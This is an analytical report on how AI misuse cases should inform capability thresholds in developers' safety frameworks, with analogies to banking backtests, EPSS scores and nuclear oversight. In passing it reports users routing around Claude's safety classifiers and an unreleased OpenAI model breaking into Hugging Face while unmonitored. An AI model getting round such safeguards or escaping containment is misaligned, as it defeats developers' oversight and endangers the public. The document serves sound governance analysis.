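The hacktivist seems the best candidate for a threshold or test problem, because one person did work that would normally take a team. But Anthropic doesn't say what the person could do beforehand, and some of the target websites may have been poorly defended. A reviewer could give the same model version a copy of the WordPress software and see whether it finds the flaw. The attack tools are easier to get than they were in 2025, since some of the attackers used PentAGI, a framework anyone can download. A developer that tests its models without such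 a framework is now testing a weaker system than ordinary criminals use.

One clear case is enough to prove that a model has an ability its rating ruled out, even though Anthropic prefers unusual cases.

The cases provide little evidence about thresholds above their own level. A Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach a pre-release Claude model and attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, but never got access to the model. The lack of cyber cases on Anthropic's most capable models is therefore partly due to limits on who could access them, and there are almost no cases with which to backtest the highest tiers.

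### Using cases to design better tests

If a backtest shows that a test missed something, past cases can help the developer write a better test. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind did this. Its researchers started with more than 12,000 instances of people using or trying to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's threat analysts. From these and other records of attacks, they selected seven kinds of attack chain: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, two kinds of attack on web applications, and attacks through unknown flaws.

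The researchers looked for bottlenecks in each chain, the stages that took attackers the most time, effort or expertise. They used records of real break-ins and asked experts to estimate how demanding each stage of historical attacks was relative to the others. An AI model that makes an easy stage easier changes little, so they concentrated on the hardest ones. They then chose 50 challenges from the security company Pattern Labs' private library to test the relevant skills. Keeping the challenges private reduces the chance that the answers were in a model's training data.

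Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could issue up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both of the simplest, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% for operational security, which includes avoiding detection, 30% for developing malware, 11% for gathering information and 6% for exploiting software flaws. They concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough abilities, and that AI of the time mainly added speed and scale.

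Those scores are far out of date, but one finding has held up well. Rodriguez and colleagues warned that most cyber tests concentrated on exploiting flaws and neglected evasion, where models already showed promise. In Guru and colleagues' later sample, 84.4% of accounts used Claude for some form of evasion, and the Russian espionage group automated its evasion. Frequent use doesn't prove uplift, but a cyber threshold based only on exploitation tests would miss much of what attackers do.

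These later cases are a fair check because the researchers didn't have them when they designed the test. A developer should likewise build its tests from one set of cases and backtest them on newer ones. Otherwise, the tests will seem to work well because they fit the cases they were built from.

The limit of 30 commands could also cause the error a backtest is meant to find. Attackers in 2026 let agents run for hours or days. A model that fails after 30 commands might succeed after 3,000, and its score would then reflect the command limit more than the threshold.

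### Counting exceptions in banking

Banking supervisors have a much more exact backtest, which goes back to the Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Each day, a bank's model forecasts a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days, and any day with a larger loss counts as an exception. Over 250 trading days, an accurate model should produce about 2.5 exceptions, though it will sometimes produce more by chance.

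The current rules, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), therefore use three zones. Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, where the results don't suggest a problem. Five to nine put it in the amber zone (formerly yellow), where the results cast doubt on the model but aren't conclusive. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the model is almost certainly faulty. The bank has to hold more capital as the number of exceptions rises above four.

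BIS also gives a table of the error probabilities behind these boundaries. It shows how often a model would land in each zone, depending on how often losses really exceed its forecast.

| True share of days with an exception | Green (0–4) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
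| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

An accurate model has about an 11% chance of being wrongly rated amber or worse, and almost no chance of being rated red. Keeping false alarms this rare lets many poor models pass. A model with twice as many exceptions as it should have is still rated green 44% of the time.

To copy this method, an AI developer would first need to forecast how many serious cases it will detect. OpenAI's description of High doesn't include a rate, so there is no way to tell how many contradictory cases are too many. A developer could predict, for example, that models below High will lead to an average of 2.5 detected serious cases a year. If cases occur independently, the same three zones would then have nearly the same false-alarm probabilities as in banking.

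Banks see all their losses, whereas a developer sees only some of the misuse. Suppose the forecast of 2.5 assumes five true cases and a 50% detection rate. If misuse doubles to ten cases while the detection rate falls to 25%, the developer still expects to detect 2.5 cases and has an 89% chance of staying in the green zone. If misuse stays the same but detection becomes perfect, the expected count rises to five and the chance of leaving the green zone is 56%, although the threshold is no worse. The zones work only if the detection rate is stable or the developer can correct for changes in it.

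Misuse cases may also arrive in bunches, because attackers can copy a framework that has worked for others. Suppose cases come in groups of five, and one group appears every two years on average. The average is still 2.5 cases a year, but the chance of at least five cases in a year rises from 11% to 39%, and the chance of at least ten rises from 0.03% to 9%. Reviewers could reduce this problem by counting each framework once, but they would then have even fewer data points.

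### Refitting scores to observed attacks

Software security offers a precedent in which the score itself changes as evidence comes in. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a known flaw within the next 30 days. Its developers fit the model to records of real exploitation and publish new scores every day. The older Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10 but doesn't predict whether anyone will exploit it.

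*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) reports that version 3 of EPSS performed 82% better than earlier versions. Version 5 came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it scored 0.633 on a measure of how well it ranks exploited flaws above the rest, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. The version 5 figures come from the company that builds the model, and outsiders have trouble checking them. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that the organisation behind EPSS doesn't share the underlying data, the model or the code.

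Outsiders can still test the published scores. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) did this for version 4 in *Ties at the Top*. They used EPSS and CVSS separately to select 5% of newly published flaws, based on the scores 30 days after publication. They then counted how many flaws in each selection the US government added to its list of exploited flaws over the next 180 days.

| Flaws published | Later listed as exploited | EPSS caught | CVSS caught | Neither caught |
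|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to December 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 21 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

EPSS did much better in 2025 but had no clear advantage in early 2026, when a different way of breaking ties between CVSS scores could have reversed the order. With only 11 flaws, one catch more or less makes a large difference. The test also measures something slightly different from what EPSS predicts, because attackers can exploit a flaw for some time before the government adds it to its list.

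Martinuz and Ceravolo rebuilt every score as it stood on the day of the decision. One flaw had an EPSS score of 0.035 a week after publication and 0.638 three weeks later, so using the later score to judge an earlier decision would have overstated how well the system predicted the risk. Reviewers of AI cases can make the same mistake if they look up a model's current rating instead of the one it had when the attack happened.

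CVSS also produced many ties in the 2025 data. Of the 1,919 places to fill, 1,678 went to flaws that shared a score of 9.8 with many others, and publication time decided which of these flaws were included. OpenAI's tiers are coarser than CVSS scores. If most frontier models end up at High, the tier will no longer help anyone decide which of them needs attention first.

EPSS can learn from its errors because it has a lot of evidence. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* mentions signs of exploitation for about 12,000 flaws every month. Each flaw also has a public identifier, and the model can learn from the many flaws that nobody exploits as well as from the exploited ones. AI developers release far fewer models, and hardly any of the misuse cases connected with them involve severe harm, so if a formula moved the High threshold automatically after each new case, the changes would mostly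 reflect chance.

It is more realistic to test scores for individual misuse cases. Anthropic, for instance, could check which banned accounts turned out to have real victims and adjust the weights in its ARiES score to match. It would need to allow for bans that stopped an attack before it harmed anyone. It would also have to remove any points the score had given for those same victims, since otherwise the test would be circular.

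### Ten incidents and a set of escalation criteria

Regulators face a similar testing problem when they decide which AI incidents companies must report. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response, and compared them with the rules in force in April 2026. The criteria form a flowchart. Reviewers ask whether AI helped cause the incident, whether the incident is in scope, and whether it is one of a few types that need immediate escalation. They then look for links with earlier incidents, assess the kind and severity of harm, and consider whether the harm could spread across borders, whether it is irreversible, and whether the incident was a near miss.

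The researchers applied the flowchart to ten documented incidents, not all of them misuse. The result was "escalate" for five, "alert" (share information or offer support) for two, and "discard" for three. The November 2025 espionage campaign qualified for immediate escalation. That is reasonable, but espionage doesn't obviously match any of the immediate triggers in the paper's summary, which are help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights, and loss of developer control.

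The criteria worked less well for harm that accumulates over many events. At the peak of one incident, people used xAI's Grok to make about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent. A single image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, below the 4 needed to escalate. The incident could be escalated only because the flowchart lets reviewers group related events. Even then, it reached only level 3 in several categories under the scale's numerical definitions, and the scale has no way to combine categories. The decision to escalate therefore seems to have depended on the researchers' judgement that the total harm was severe.

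An alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin was classified as "discard" because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved and the accused already knew some toxicology. That classification may be right for an international alarm system. But a developer reviewing its biological threshold should not drop the case for those reasons, because it needs the missing facts about the model and the uplift to do the review.

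Gomez and colleagues also find gaps in existing law. Most triggers in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require harm to have occurred. Under SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The law's threshold for catastrophic harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, so a breach that seriously affects 10,000 people can fall below it. Some of the EU's wording is hard to apply because a developer has no practical way to measure from its own data whether someone has suffered "serious harm to a person's health". The triggers in both laws also apply to separate events, so they can miss continuing low-level harm across a large population.

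The study cannot give an error rate for the criteria. The same team wrote them, chose the incidents and judged the results, and there was no independent list of incidents that deserved escalation. The researchers acknowledge that other assessors might have judged differently.

Their most useful technique for a threshold review is to change one fact about an incident and see whether the classification changes. In the hospital attack, reviewers could vary the crew's experience. If the crew had no history of network break-ins, the case points to a missed ability or a threshold that is too high. If an old forum post shows that one member had spent five years breaking into company networks, the crew may not have needed any uplift to cause the harm. When the diagnosis depends on a single fact, investigators know what to find out before anyone moves the threshold.

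## Deciding whether to revise a threshold

Moving the threshold is a drastic response to a serious misuse case, and developers have other options. The table lists the possible responses from least to most drastic.

| Response | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Change a classifier | One confirmed case with a recognisable pattern, and an estimate of how many harmless users the change would block |
| Change who gets access | Several cases that depend on the same ability or route of access, and a practical way to identify legitimate users |
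| Change a test | A retest in which the model, given the attackers' tools, does something it failed to do in the original test |
| Reclassify a model | Results from a better test, or a well-documented case, that match the existing description of the higher tier |
| Reword or move a threshold | To reword it, a case that competent reviewers classify differently; to move it, severe harm with clear uplift from a model that a sound test still places below the threshold |
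| Add or drop a category | To add one, a plausible route to severe harm that no category covers; to drop one, evidence that the harm can't be severe enough or that other controls are sufficient |

The heavier responses need stronger evidence because mistakes in them are harder to undo. A developer can withdraw a bad classifier within days, but a misplaced threshold affects the rating of every later model, and other companies or regulators may copy it before anyone notices the mistake.

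In the hospital example, a crew used a model rated below High to break into a well-defended hospital group without a skilled person directing the model. The developer can block the crew's method immediately, then repeat its tests with the crew's attack tools and reclassify the model as High if it breaks into similar networks. The threshold can stay the same because the description of High already covers what the model did.

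Misuse cases matter less when a developer adds or drops a category. The developer shouldn't wait for a biological attack before writing a biological threshold. It also shouldn't drop a category merely because it has found no cases, since poor detection would produce the same result.

Bigger changes usually need more senior approval too. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Changing a classifier presumably needs far fewer approvals, which gives staff a reason to prefer it.

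### When tightening is worth the cost

A simple rule is to tighten a threshold when

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the threshold is wrong, L is the loss that tightening would avoid if it is wrong, and C is the cost of tightening.

In the earlier factory example, the developer accepts up to $60 million of expected harm a year, or three attempts at $20 million each. It detected three attempts, and at a 50% detection rate there is a 53% chance that the true rate is above three a year. If so, the expected harm averages about $88 million a year. Suppose lowering the High threshold to cover this model would bring in safeguards that prevent half of that harm, or $44 million, and would cost $15 million a year in lost sales and blocked legitimate work. Then p × L is 0.53 × $44 million, or about $23 million, which is more than the $15 million cost, so the developer should lower the threshold.

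Tightening is worthwhile whenever p is above C / L, which here is 15 / 44, or 34%. The developer should therefore tighten unless it is at least about 66% sure the threshold is right. With perfect detection, p would fall to 29% and the avoided loss to about $39 million. The expected saving would then be about $11 million, less than the $15 million cost of tightening, so the developer should leave the threshold alone.

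The same arithmetic shows why a cheaper response often comes first. Suppose a new classifier costs $1 million a year and would prevent $22 million of the $44 million. It is worth installing if p is above about 5%. With the classifier running, a lower threshold would avoid only the other $22 million, and 0.53 × $22 million is about $12 million, less than the $15 million cost. The developer would therefore install the classifier and leave the threshold unchanged. But a classifier built from three known attempts may miss the next group's methods. If it therefore prevented much less than $22 million, lowering the threshold would again be worth its cost.

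C can be large. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models adds roughly 20% to the computing those models need. Restrictions can also hurt legitimate users. According to Help Net Security, partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing used the company's Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July 2026. If a restriction shut those partners out, C would include the flaws they would otherwise have found and fixed. Changing who gets access can therefore be better than restricting everyone.

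The developer pays much of C, while other people suffer most of L, so it has a motive to overestimate C and underestimate L. The rule is also unreliable for rare catastrophes. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, a 1 in 10,000 chance that the threshold permits it justifies spending $100 million, but a 1 in a million chance justifies only $1 million. Nobody can currently tell those two probabilities apart for biological weapons. The rule is much more useful for extortion and fraud.

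### Whether loosening should be harder than tightening

The decision rule applies to both tightening and loosening a threshold, but there are good reasons to demand more evidence for loosening. If a threshold is too high, people could die, and nobody can recall open weights once people have downloaded them. Setting it too low mostly wastes money and blocks useful work until someone corrects it. The evidence for loosening is also weaker, because a lack of misuse cases may mean only that the safeguards are working.

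OpenAI acted on this kind of asymmetry with Astra. On 7 August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for the model. OpenAI paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls, and confirmed the rating more than three weeks later. Waiting for certainty would have left a possibly Critical model under weaker controls in the meantime.

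Commercial pressure mostly favours loosening thresholds. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be a troubling trend if companies downgraded risks just as their models came close to posing them (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*).

On the other hand, early thresholds are guesses, and some will be too strict. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help. In October 2024, the company decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not require those safeguards, and it replaced the threshold with a checkpoint that leads to further evaluation. A strong rule against loosening thresholds would have kept the original requirement in place even though Anthropic no longer thought it was necessary.

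Mistakes would also accumulate if nobody could reverse them. If each annual review has a 10% chance of tightening a threshold by mistake, there is a 65% chance of at least one such mistake in ten years. Reviewers who know they can't undo a decision may hesitate to tighten a threshold when they should.

Some asymmetry between tightening and loosening a threshold still seems justified, especially for open weights. The two could require different kinds of evidence. Misuse cases alone could justify tightening, while loosening would require evidence that the risk is low, such as a controlled trial that finds little uplift. Every emergency tightening could also come with a review date, so that a response to a false alarm doesn't become permanent by default.

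OpenAI's leaders have proposed a similar condition for limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want shared limits that companies could adjust as confidence in safety methods grows. The proposal doesn't settle how anyone would enforce them.

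### Fixing triggers before the data arrive

A developer can decide in advance what evidence will lead to which response. Otherwise, people will decide after they have seen the data and know how a stricter rating would affect a launch, and they can usually find a reason to treat the latest case as an exception.

Anthropic used to tie levels of model ability to fixed sets of safeguards, which it called AI Safety Levels. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that, from an outsider's perspective, their main purpose was to bind the company. For future models, version 3.0 of the policy instead calls for a strong argument that the risk is under control, and thezvi objects that Anthropic presumably decides whether its own argument is strong. Fixed commitments can be workable, since Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* acknowledges that the third level of safeguards,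 which the company activated in May 2025, proved feasible overall.

Anthropic's experience also provides some of the best arguments against fixed triggers. Its first policy specified evaluations in advance. The company dropped this approach in 2024 because predefined tests could miss new risks or be too conservative, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The policy also required tests every three months. Anthropic (2026) admits that it completed one round three days late because staff were improving the tests, and that it then extended the interval to six months. The better tests were probably worth the delay, though a critic could fairly say that Anthropic missed a deadline and then relaxed it.

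GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* takes a similar view of the later rewrite. It concludes that a company's being honest about its constraints is better, on balance, than its keeping commitments it won't follow.

A trigger set at a fixed number of detected misuse cases has the same weakness as the banking zones, because better detection can set it off without any increase in misuse. A developer could also spend less on detection to avoid setting it off.

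A developer could avoid some of these problems by deciding in advance what triggers a review, while leaving the outcome open. It could commit to start a review within 30 days of any confirmed case in which a model rated below High did something the description of High covers, and to treat the model as High until the review ends. Reviewers could still conclude that the attackers needed no uplift, but they could not put off the question until after the next launch.

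### The nuclear regulator's action matrix

Fixed triggers have a precedent in nuclear regulation. In 2000, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) introduced an oversight system that grades faults at power plants by colour. The colour depends mainly on how much the fault raises the core-damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that would badly damage the fuel.

| Colour | Increase in core-damage frequency, per reactor-year | Typical response to one finding |
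|---|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in a million | Routine inspection continues while the plant corrects the fault |
| White | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | The NRC inspects the plant's analysis of the cause and its repair |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A broader inspection also checks whether the same cause has affected other equipment |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 | The NRC inspects the whole plant in depth, and senior officials become involved |

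An action matrix then combines the findings with other performance measures to set the response for the whole plant. For example, three white findings in the same safety area have the same effect as one yellow finding. If performance becomes unacceptable, the NRC does not allow the plant to operate.

Suppose a broken backup pump raises the core-damage frequency by 20 in a million a year while it is broken. If the plant repairs it after three months, the increase averaged over the year is a quarter of that, or 5 in a million, and the finding is white. If the pump stays broken all year, the finding is yellow. Neither finding requires an accident. A developer could likewise grade a misuse case by the harm it shows is possible, even if a ban stopped the attackers before they found a victim.

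The bands are also wide. With tenfold bands, the factory developer's estimates of $50 million and $67 million would lead to the same response, whereas a $60 million limit would separate them. But even tenfold bands may be too narrow for some AI estimates, such as those on which Murray and colleagues' human and simulated experts disagreed.

NRC staff can depart from the matrix, but they need a senior official's approval and must document their reasons. A developer could use the same arrangement to handle unusual cases without giving up its triggers.

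The main obstacle to copying the matrix is the calculation behind the colours. Nuclear analysts have detailed risk models for each plant and decades of data on equipment failures. An AI developer would need a comparable way to estimate the added expected harm from a misuse case, but its inputs are much weaker. The matrix also doesn't help decide whether the bands are in the right place, because the NRC doesn't redraw them when one plant performs badly. It is therefore a better model for changing safeguards, access, tests and ratings than for moving a threshold.

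### How Anthropic used its misuse findings

Anthropic's public responses to misuse have mostly been changes to classifiers, detection and access. It changed its detectors after the study of 832 banned accounts, and Guru and colleagues report that it now also uses its Cyber Verification Program to let defenders continue higher-risk work that attackers also do.

Help Net Security reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had expanded the programme to three levels of access:

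- **Defence.** Security teams and some individual researchers can analyse malware and investigate incidents. Anthropic aims to answer applications within a few days.
- **Red team.** Organisations can also simulate attacks on systems they have permission to test. Anthropic may take a few weeks to review them, and individual researchers can't currently apply.
- **Specialised.** A small number of organisations can test systems such as power grids and telecom networks. Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government.

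With some exceptions, members must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Retaining the data may improve the detection rate among vetted users, which would help in comparing their misuse with the public's.

The findings did not lead to a cyber threshold, and Anthropic dropped cyber operations from its policy in February 2026, three months after it disclosed the espionage campaign. The changelog gives no specific reason. thezvi speculates that Anthropic dropped the category because its models would have passed every cyber test. The policy covers only catastrophic risks and leaves many others to Anthropic's usage rules, so another possibility is that Anthropic did not consider the known attacks catastrophic.

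### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, included persuasion among its tracked categories. A model would have reached Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Version 2, published in April 2025, removed the category. Goldman and Kahn report that OpenAI stopped testing models for this risk before releasing them, and chose instead to restrict their use in political campaigns and lobbying and to monitor how people used them.

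OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi accepts that many aspects of the problem need a response from society but argues that this doesn't excuse OpenAI from dealing with it. The old Critical description supports that objection, because a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their interests might well cause severe harm. Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, also called the change a mistake. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn defended it, saying that persuasion is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than help with weapons or cyberattacks.

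Influence operations that OpenAI detected could have informed this argument, but OpenAI's stated reason wasn't based on them. The later Russian operation with the front think tank wouldn't have settled the argument, because it revealed little about how persuasive the model was.

OpenAI has since covered harmful manipulation in another document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May 2026 to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the EU. This did not restore the old category, because OpenAI keeps the two frameworks separate and may define catastrophic risk differently in each.

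### The rewrite after Hugging Face

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin attributes the decision to the evidence that Astra might be Critical and to the July break-in at Hugging Face by an unreleased OpenAI model. Astra played no part in the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports OpenAI's explanation that its models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds in a document that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI also stressed that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in.

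The Hugging Face case exposed a mistake in judging a model's abilities. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for every model at least as capable as its earlier Sol model. The monitoring is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity.

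OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes further changes since the incident. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and no longer relies on isolated test environments alone to contain them. A model has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI could make these changes to safeguards and review procedures without moving a capability threshold.

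OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by the start of December 2026, so it is unclear whether the new version will say how incidents or misuse cases should affect a threshold.

### Whether a misuse case has moved a threshold

No published capability threshold appears to have changed because of a misuse case. The table lists the main changes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made to their thresholds and categories, and the reasons they gave.

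| Date | Framework | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Turned the threshold for self-copying models into a checkpoint; added one for AI research | The original level did not require stronger safeguards; automated research could outpace safety evaluation |
| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Added a threshold for help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes; split the one for AI research | To clarify which abilities need safeguards beyond the existing ones |
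| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Dropped persuasion | It did not fit the definition of severe harm |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | Added harmful manipulation | The company's research on how models manipulate people |
| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Rewrote the policy and dropped cyber operations | For the rewrite as a whole, one company cannot control industry-wide risk alone |
| May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | To match the threat more closely |
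| July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Revised the threshold for automated research | Discussion had revealed an ambiguity |

Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024 and a second version in February 2025. It added harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, although the two companies had access to much the same public evidence. The tracked tiers Google introduced in September 2026 did not replace any existing threshold.

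In May 2026, Anthropic lowered the severity needed to reach its threshold for novel weapons. As thezvi describes version 3.0, the weapons had to threaten damage far beyond that of COVID-19, whereas under the current wording comparable damage is enough. Anthropic attributes the revision to a better description of the threat and mentions no attempted attack.

Incidents have affected Anthropic's risk estimates more visibly. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised its assessment of the risk from its models in February 2026 from very low to low, after finding that it had overlooked a gap in its safeguards. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* describes a similar increase for smaller hazards, such as models tampering with an organisation's systems, after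 security incidents involving Anthropic's models. In both cases Anthropic changed its risk estimate but not its capability thresholds.

Developers can also tighten their standards without an incident. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks after raising the safety and security standards for starting it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that chief executive Dario Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

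Misuse cases may have influenced some of these decisions privately. But their absence from the published reasons is not very surprising, because the frameworks mainly concern disasters far larger than any known misuse case. An extortion case can still show that a model has an ability its rating ruled out, but the usual remedy is a better test or a higher rating. To justify moving the threshold itself, a developer would need a risk model as well as the case to show that the ability could lead to such a disaster at a lower level than the developer had assumed.

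## How tiers drift toward past incidents

A developer can follow every step described so far and still end up with tiers that fit past incidents. At each review, the developer compares the tiers with detected cases and corrects the mismatches. After enough reviews, the tiers describe recorded harms well but are no better than before at describing unrecorded ones. Each revision can be reasonable, so reviewers have to look for this drift deliberately.

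### Five routes to drift

Tiers based on past incidents can give too little weight to rare large harms compared with frequent small ones. Suppose people use a model for 2,000 frauds a year at $50,000 each, and the same model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that costs $100 billion. Fraud and disaster each account for $100 million of expected harm a year. After ten years, the developer could have 20,000 frauds on file, but there is a 99% chance that the disaster would not have happened.

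The same drift can happen within one kind of misuse. Lateral movement made up only 0.7% of the observations in Guru and colleagues' study of banned accounts, but it was the best marker of a high-scoring attacker. A developer that wrote test questions in proportion to how often attackers used each technique would give lateral movement about one question in 140. Reviewers can spot this drift in the budget for staff time and new tests. If that budget follows the number of cases, categories without cases will go years without a review.

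Effective safeguards can make a danger look small because the attacks they stop never become serious cases. In 2026, Anthropic's classifiers blocked a bird flu researcher's requests on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest. Anthropic judged that their help was mainly clerical. A reviewer who saw only that judgement might conclude that Claude adds little to such research, when the case shows only that the two weak models added little. Blocked users can also switch to other companies' models. One reseller platform automatically did this for them, sending a competitor's model the prompts that Claude would refuse, which would make Anthropic's own records look better without changing the research. It is a warning sign when someone proposes relaxing a safeguard because there have been few cases in the category where that safeguard is strongest.

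Categories copied from past attacks can miss new behaviour. ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack methods, has an entry for each step of an attack run entirely by an AI system, but none for the AI system running the whole attack. The record of such an attack therefore looks complete even though it leaves out what connects the steps. If investigators keep describing something in their notes that the form has no box for, while the "other" category stays empty for years, the categories are out of date.

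Developers also tend to add new categories after the cases have occurred. In September 2026, Anthropic named conventional weapons as a kind of misuse it had identified since its previous report, and described six cases. It developed new tests of weapons development and targeting alongside the report. By the time it banned one group in Yemen, the group had test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and built simulation software that works without Claude. Adding the category was a good response to the cases, but it came too late to stop the group from building that software.

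When case tiers are defined by percentile, their cut-offs rise as cases get worse. Suppose a developer grades the worst 5% of cases as critical, which in the first year means losses above $2 million. If every loss triples the next year, the cut-off becomes $6 million. A $4 million case that would have been critical is now only high, and the share of critical cases is still 5%. If losses rise but the share of critical cases stays constant, that is therefore a sign of drift. ARiES, Anthropic's case score, can't be using percentiles recalculated every six months, because those would have kept the share of accounts above its low tier constant, and that share rose between the two halves of the study.

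A score meant to identify unusual attackers can have a similar problem. Guru and colleagues expect that techniques such as lateral movement will no longer distinguish the riskiest attackers if more people use them, and that analysts will need another way to find those attackers. That makes sense for deciding whom to investigate first, but for setting a threshold, an attack that many people can carry out is more worrying than one that only a few can.

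Finally, rivals' models or earlier misuse can become the baseline for measuring added risk. Suppose each new model lets criminals do 10% more damage than the best model already available, and the threshold is a 50% increase. No model crosses the threshold, but after ten models the damage is 2.6 times as high as at the start. Several companies can raise the baseline for one another in this way, since each can truthfully say that its model adds little to what the others offer. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed and say publicly that it was making an adjustment.

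Comparing a new model with what is already available is useful for a release decision, because withholding the model prevents little harm if attackers can get the same help from a rival's. But the tier should describe how dangerous the model is, so it needs a fixed baseline, such as Google DeepMind's comparison with a world without generative AI. Reviewers should be suspicious if the baseline date moves forward at each assessment and nobody reports the total increase since the first.

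### The chance of a new worst case

Even a complete record of past cases can be a poor guide to the worst case ahead. Suppose a developer has *n* years of records. If the years are alike, next year is as likely as any recorded year to contain the worst case of all *n* + 1 years. The chance that next year's worst case exceeds all the previous ones is therefore 1/(*n* + 1), or one in six after five years of records.

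The chance of a new worst case grows quickly over longer periods. After *n* years of data, the chance that at least one of the next *m* years brings a new worst case is *m*/(*n* + *m*), so after five years of data there is a 50% chance of one in the next five. This holds however harm varies from case to case, as long as the years are alike.

AI misuse probably differs from year to year. If next year has twice as many cases as each of the past five, and the cases are otherwise similar, the chance of a new record rises from 1/6 to 2/7, or 29%. If the number of cases has doubled every year and does so again, next year has 32 cases for every 31 in the previous five years combined, and the chance is 32/63, or 51%. Models that make each attack more damaging would raise the chance further, while better defences would lower it.

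A new record can also be far worse than the old one. In a Pareto distribution, a common model for heavy-tailed losses, an exponent of 1 means half of record-breaking cases are at least twice as bad as the old record, and one in ten is at least ten times as bad. Nobody has established the right exponent for AI misuse, but a developer that sets the top of its severity scale at the worst case it has seen should expect to have to raise it before long.

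### Ten years of losses in banking

The Basel Committee, which also designed the three-zone backtest, has written past losses directly into a capital requirement. The rule covers operational risk, which means losses from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events such as fraud. In its standard form, it is:

capital = BIC × ILM

ILM = ln(e − 1 + (LC / BIC)^0.8)

The business indicator component (BIC) depends on the size of the bank's business. The loss component (LC) is 15 times the bank's average annual operational loss over the past ten years. The internal loss multiplier (ILM) is 1 when LC equals BIC. The power of 0.8 and the logarithm in its formula reduce the effect of very large losses.

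Suppose a bank's business indicator is €10 billion. The rule takes 12% of the first €1 billion and 15% of the other €9 billion, so BIC is €1.47 billion.

| Past ten years | Average annual loss | LC | ILM | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No losses | €0 | €0 | 0.54 | €0.80bn |
| Steady losses | €98m | €1.47bn | 1.00 | €1.47bn |
| Same losses plus one of €980m | €196m | €2.94bn | 1.24 | €1.82bn |

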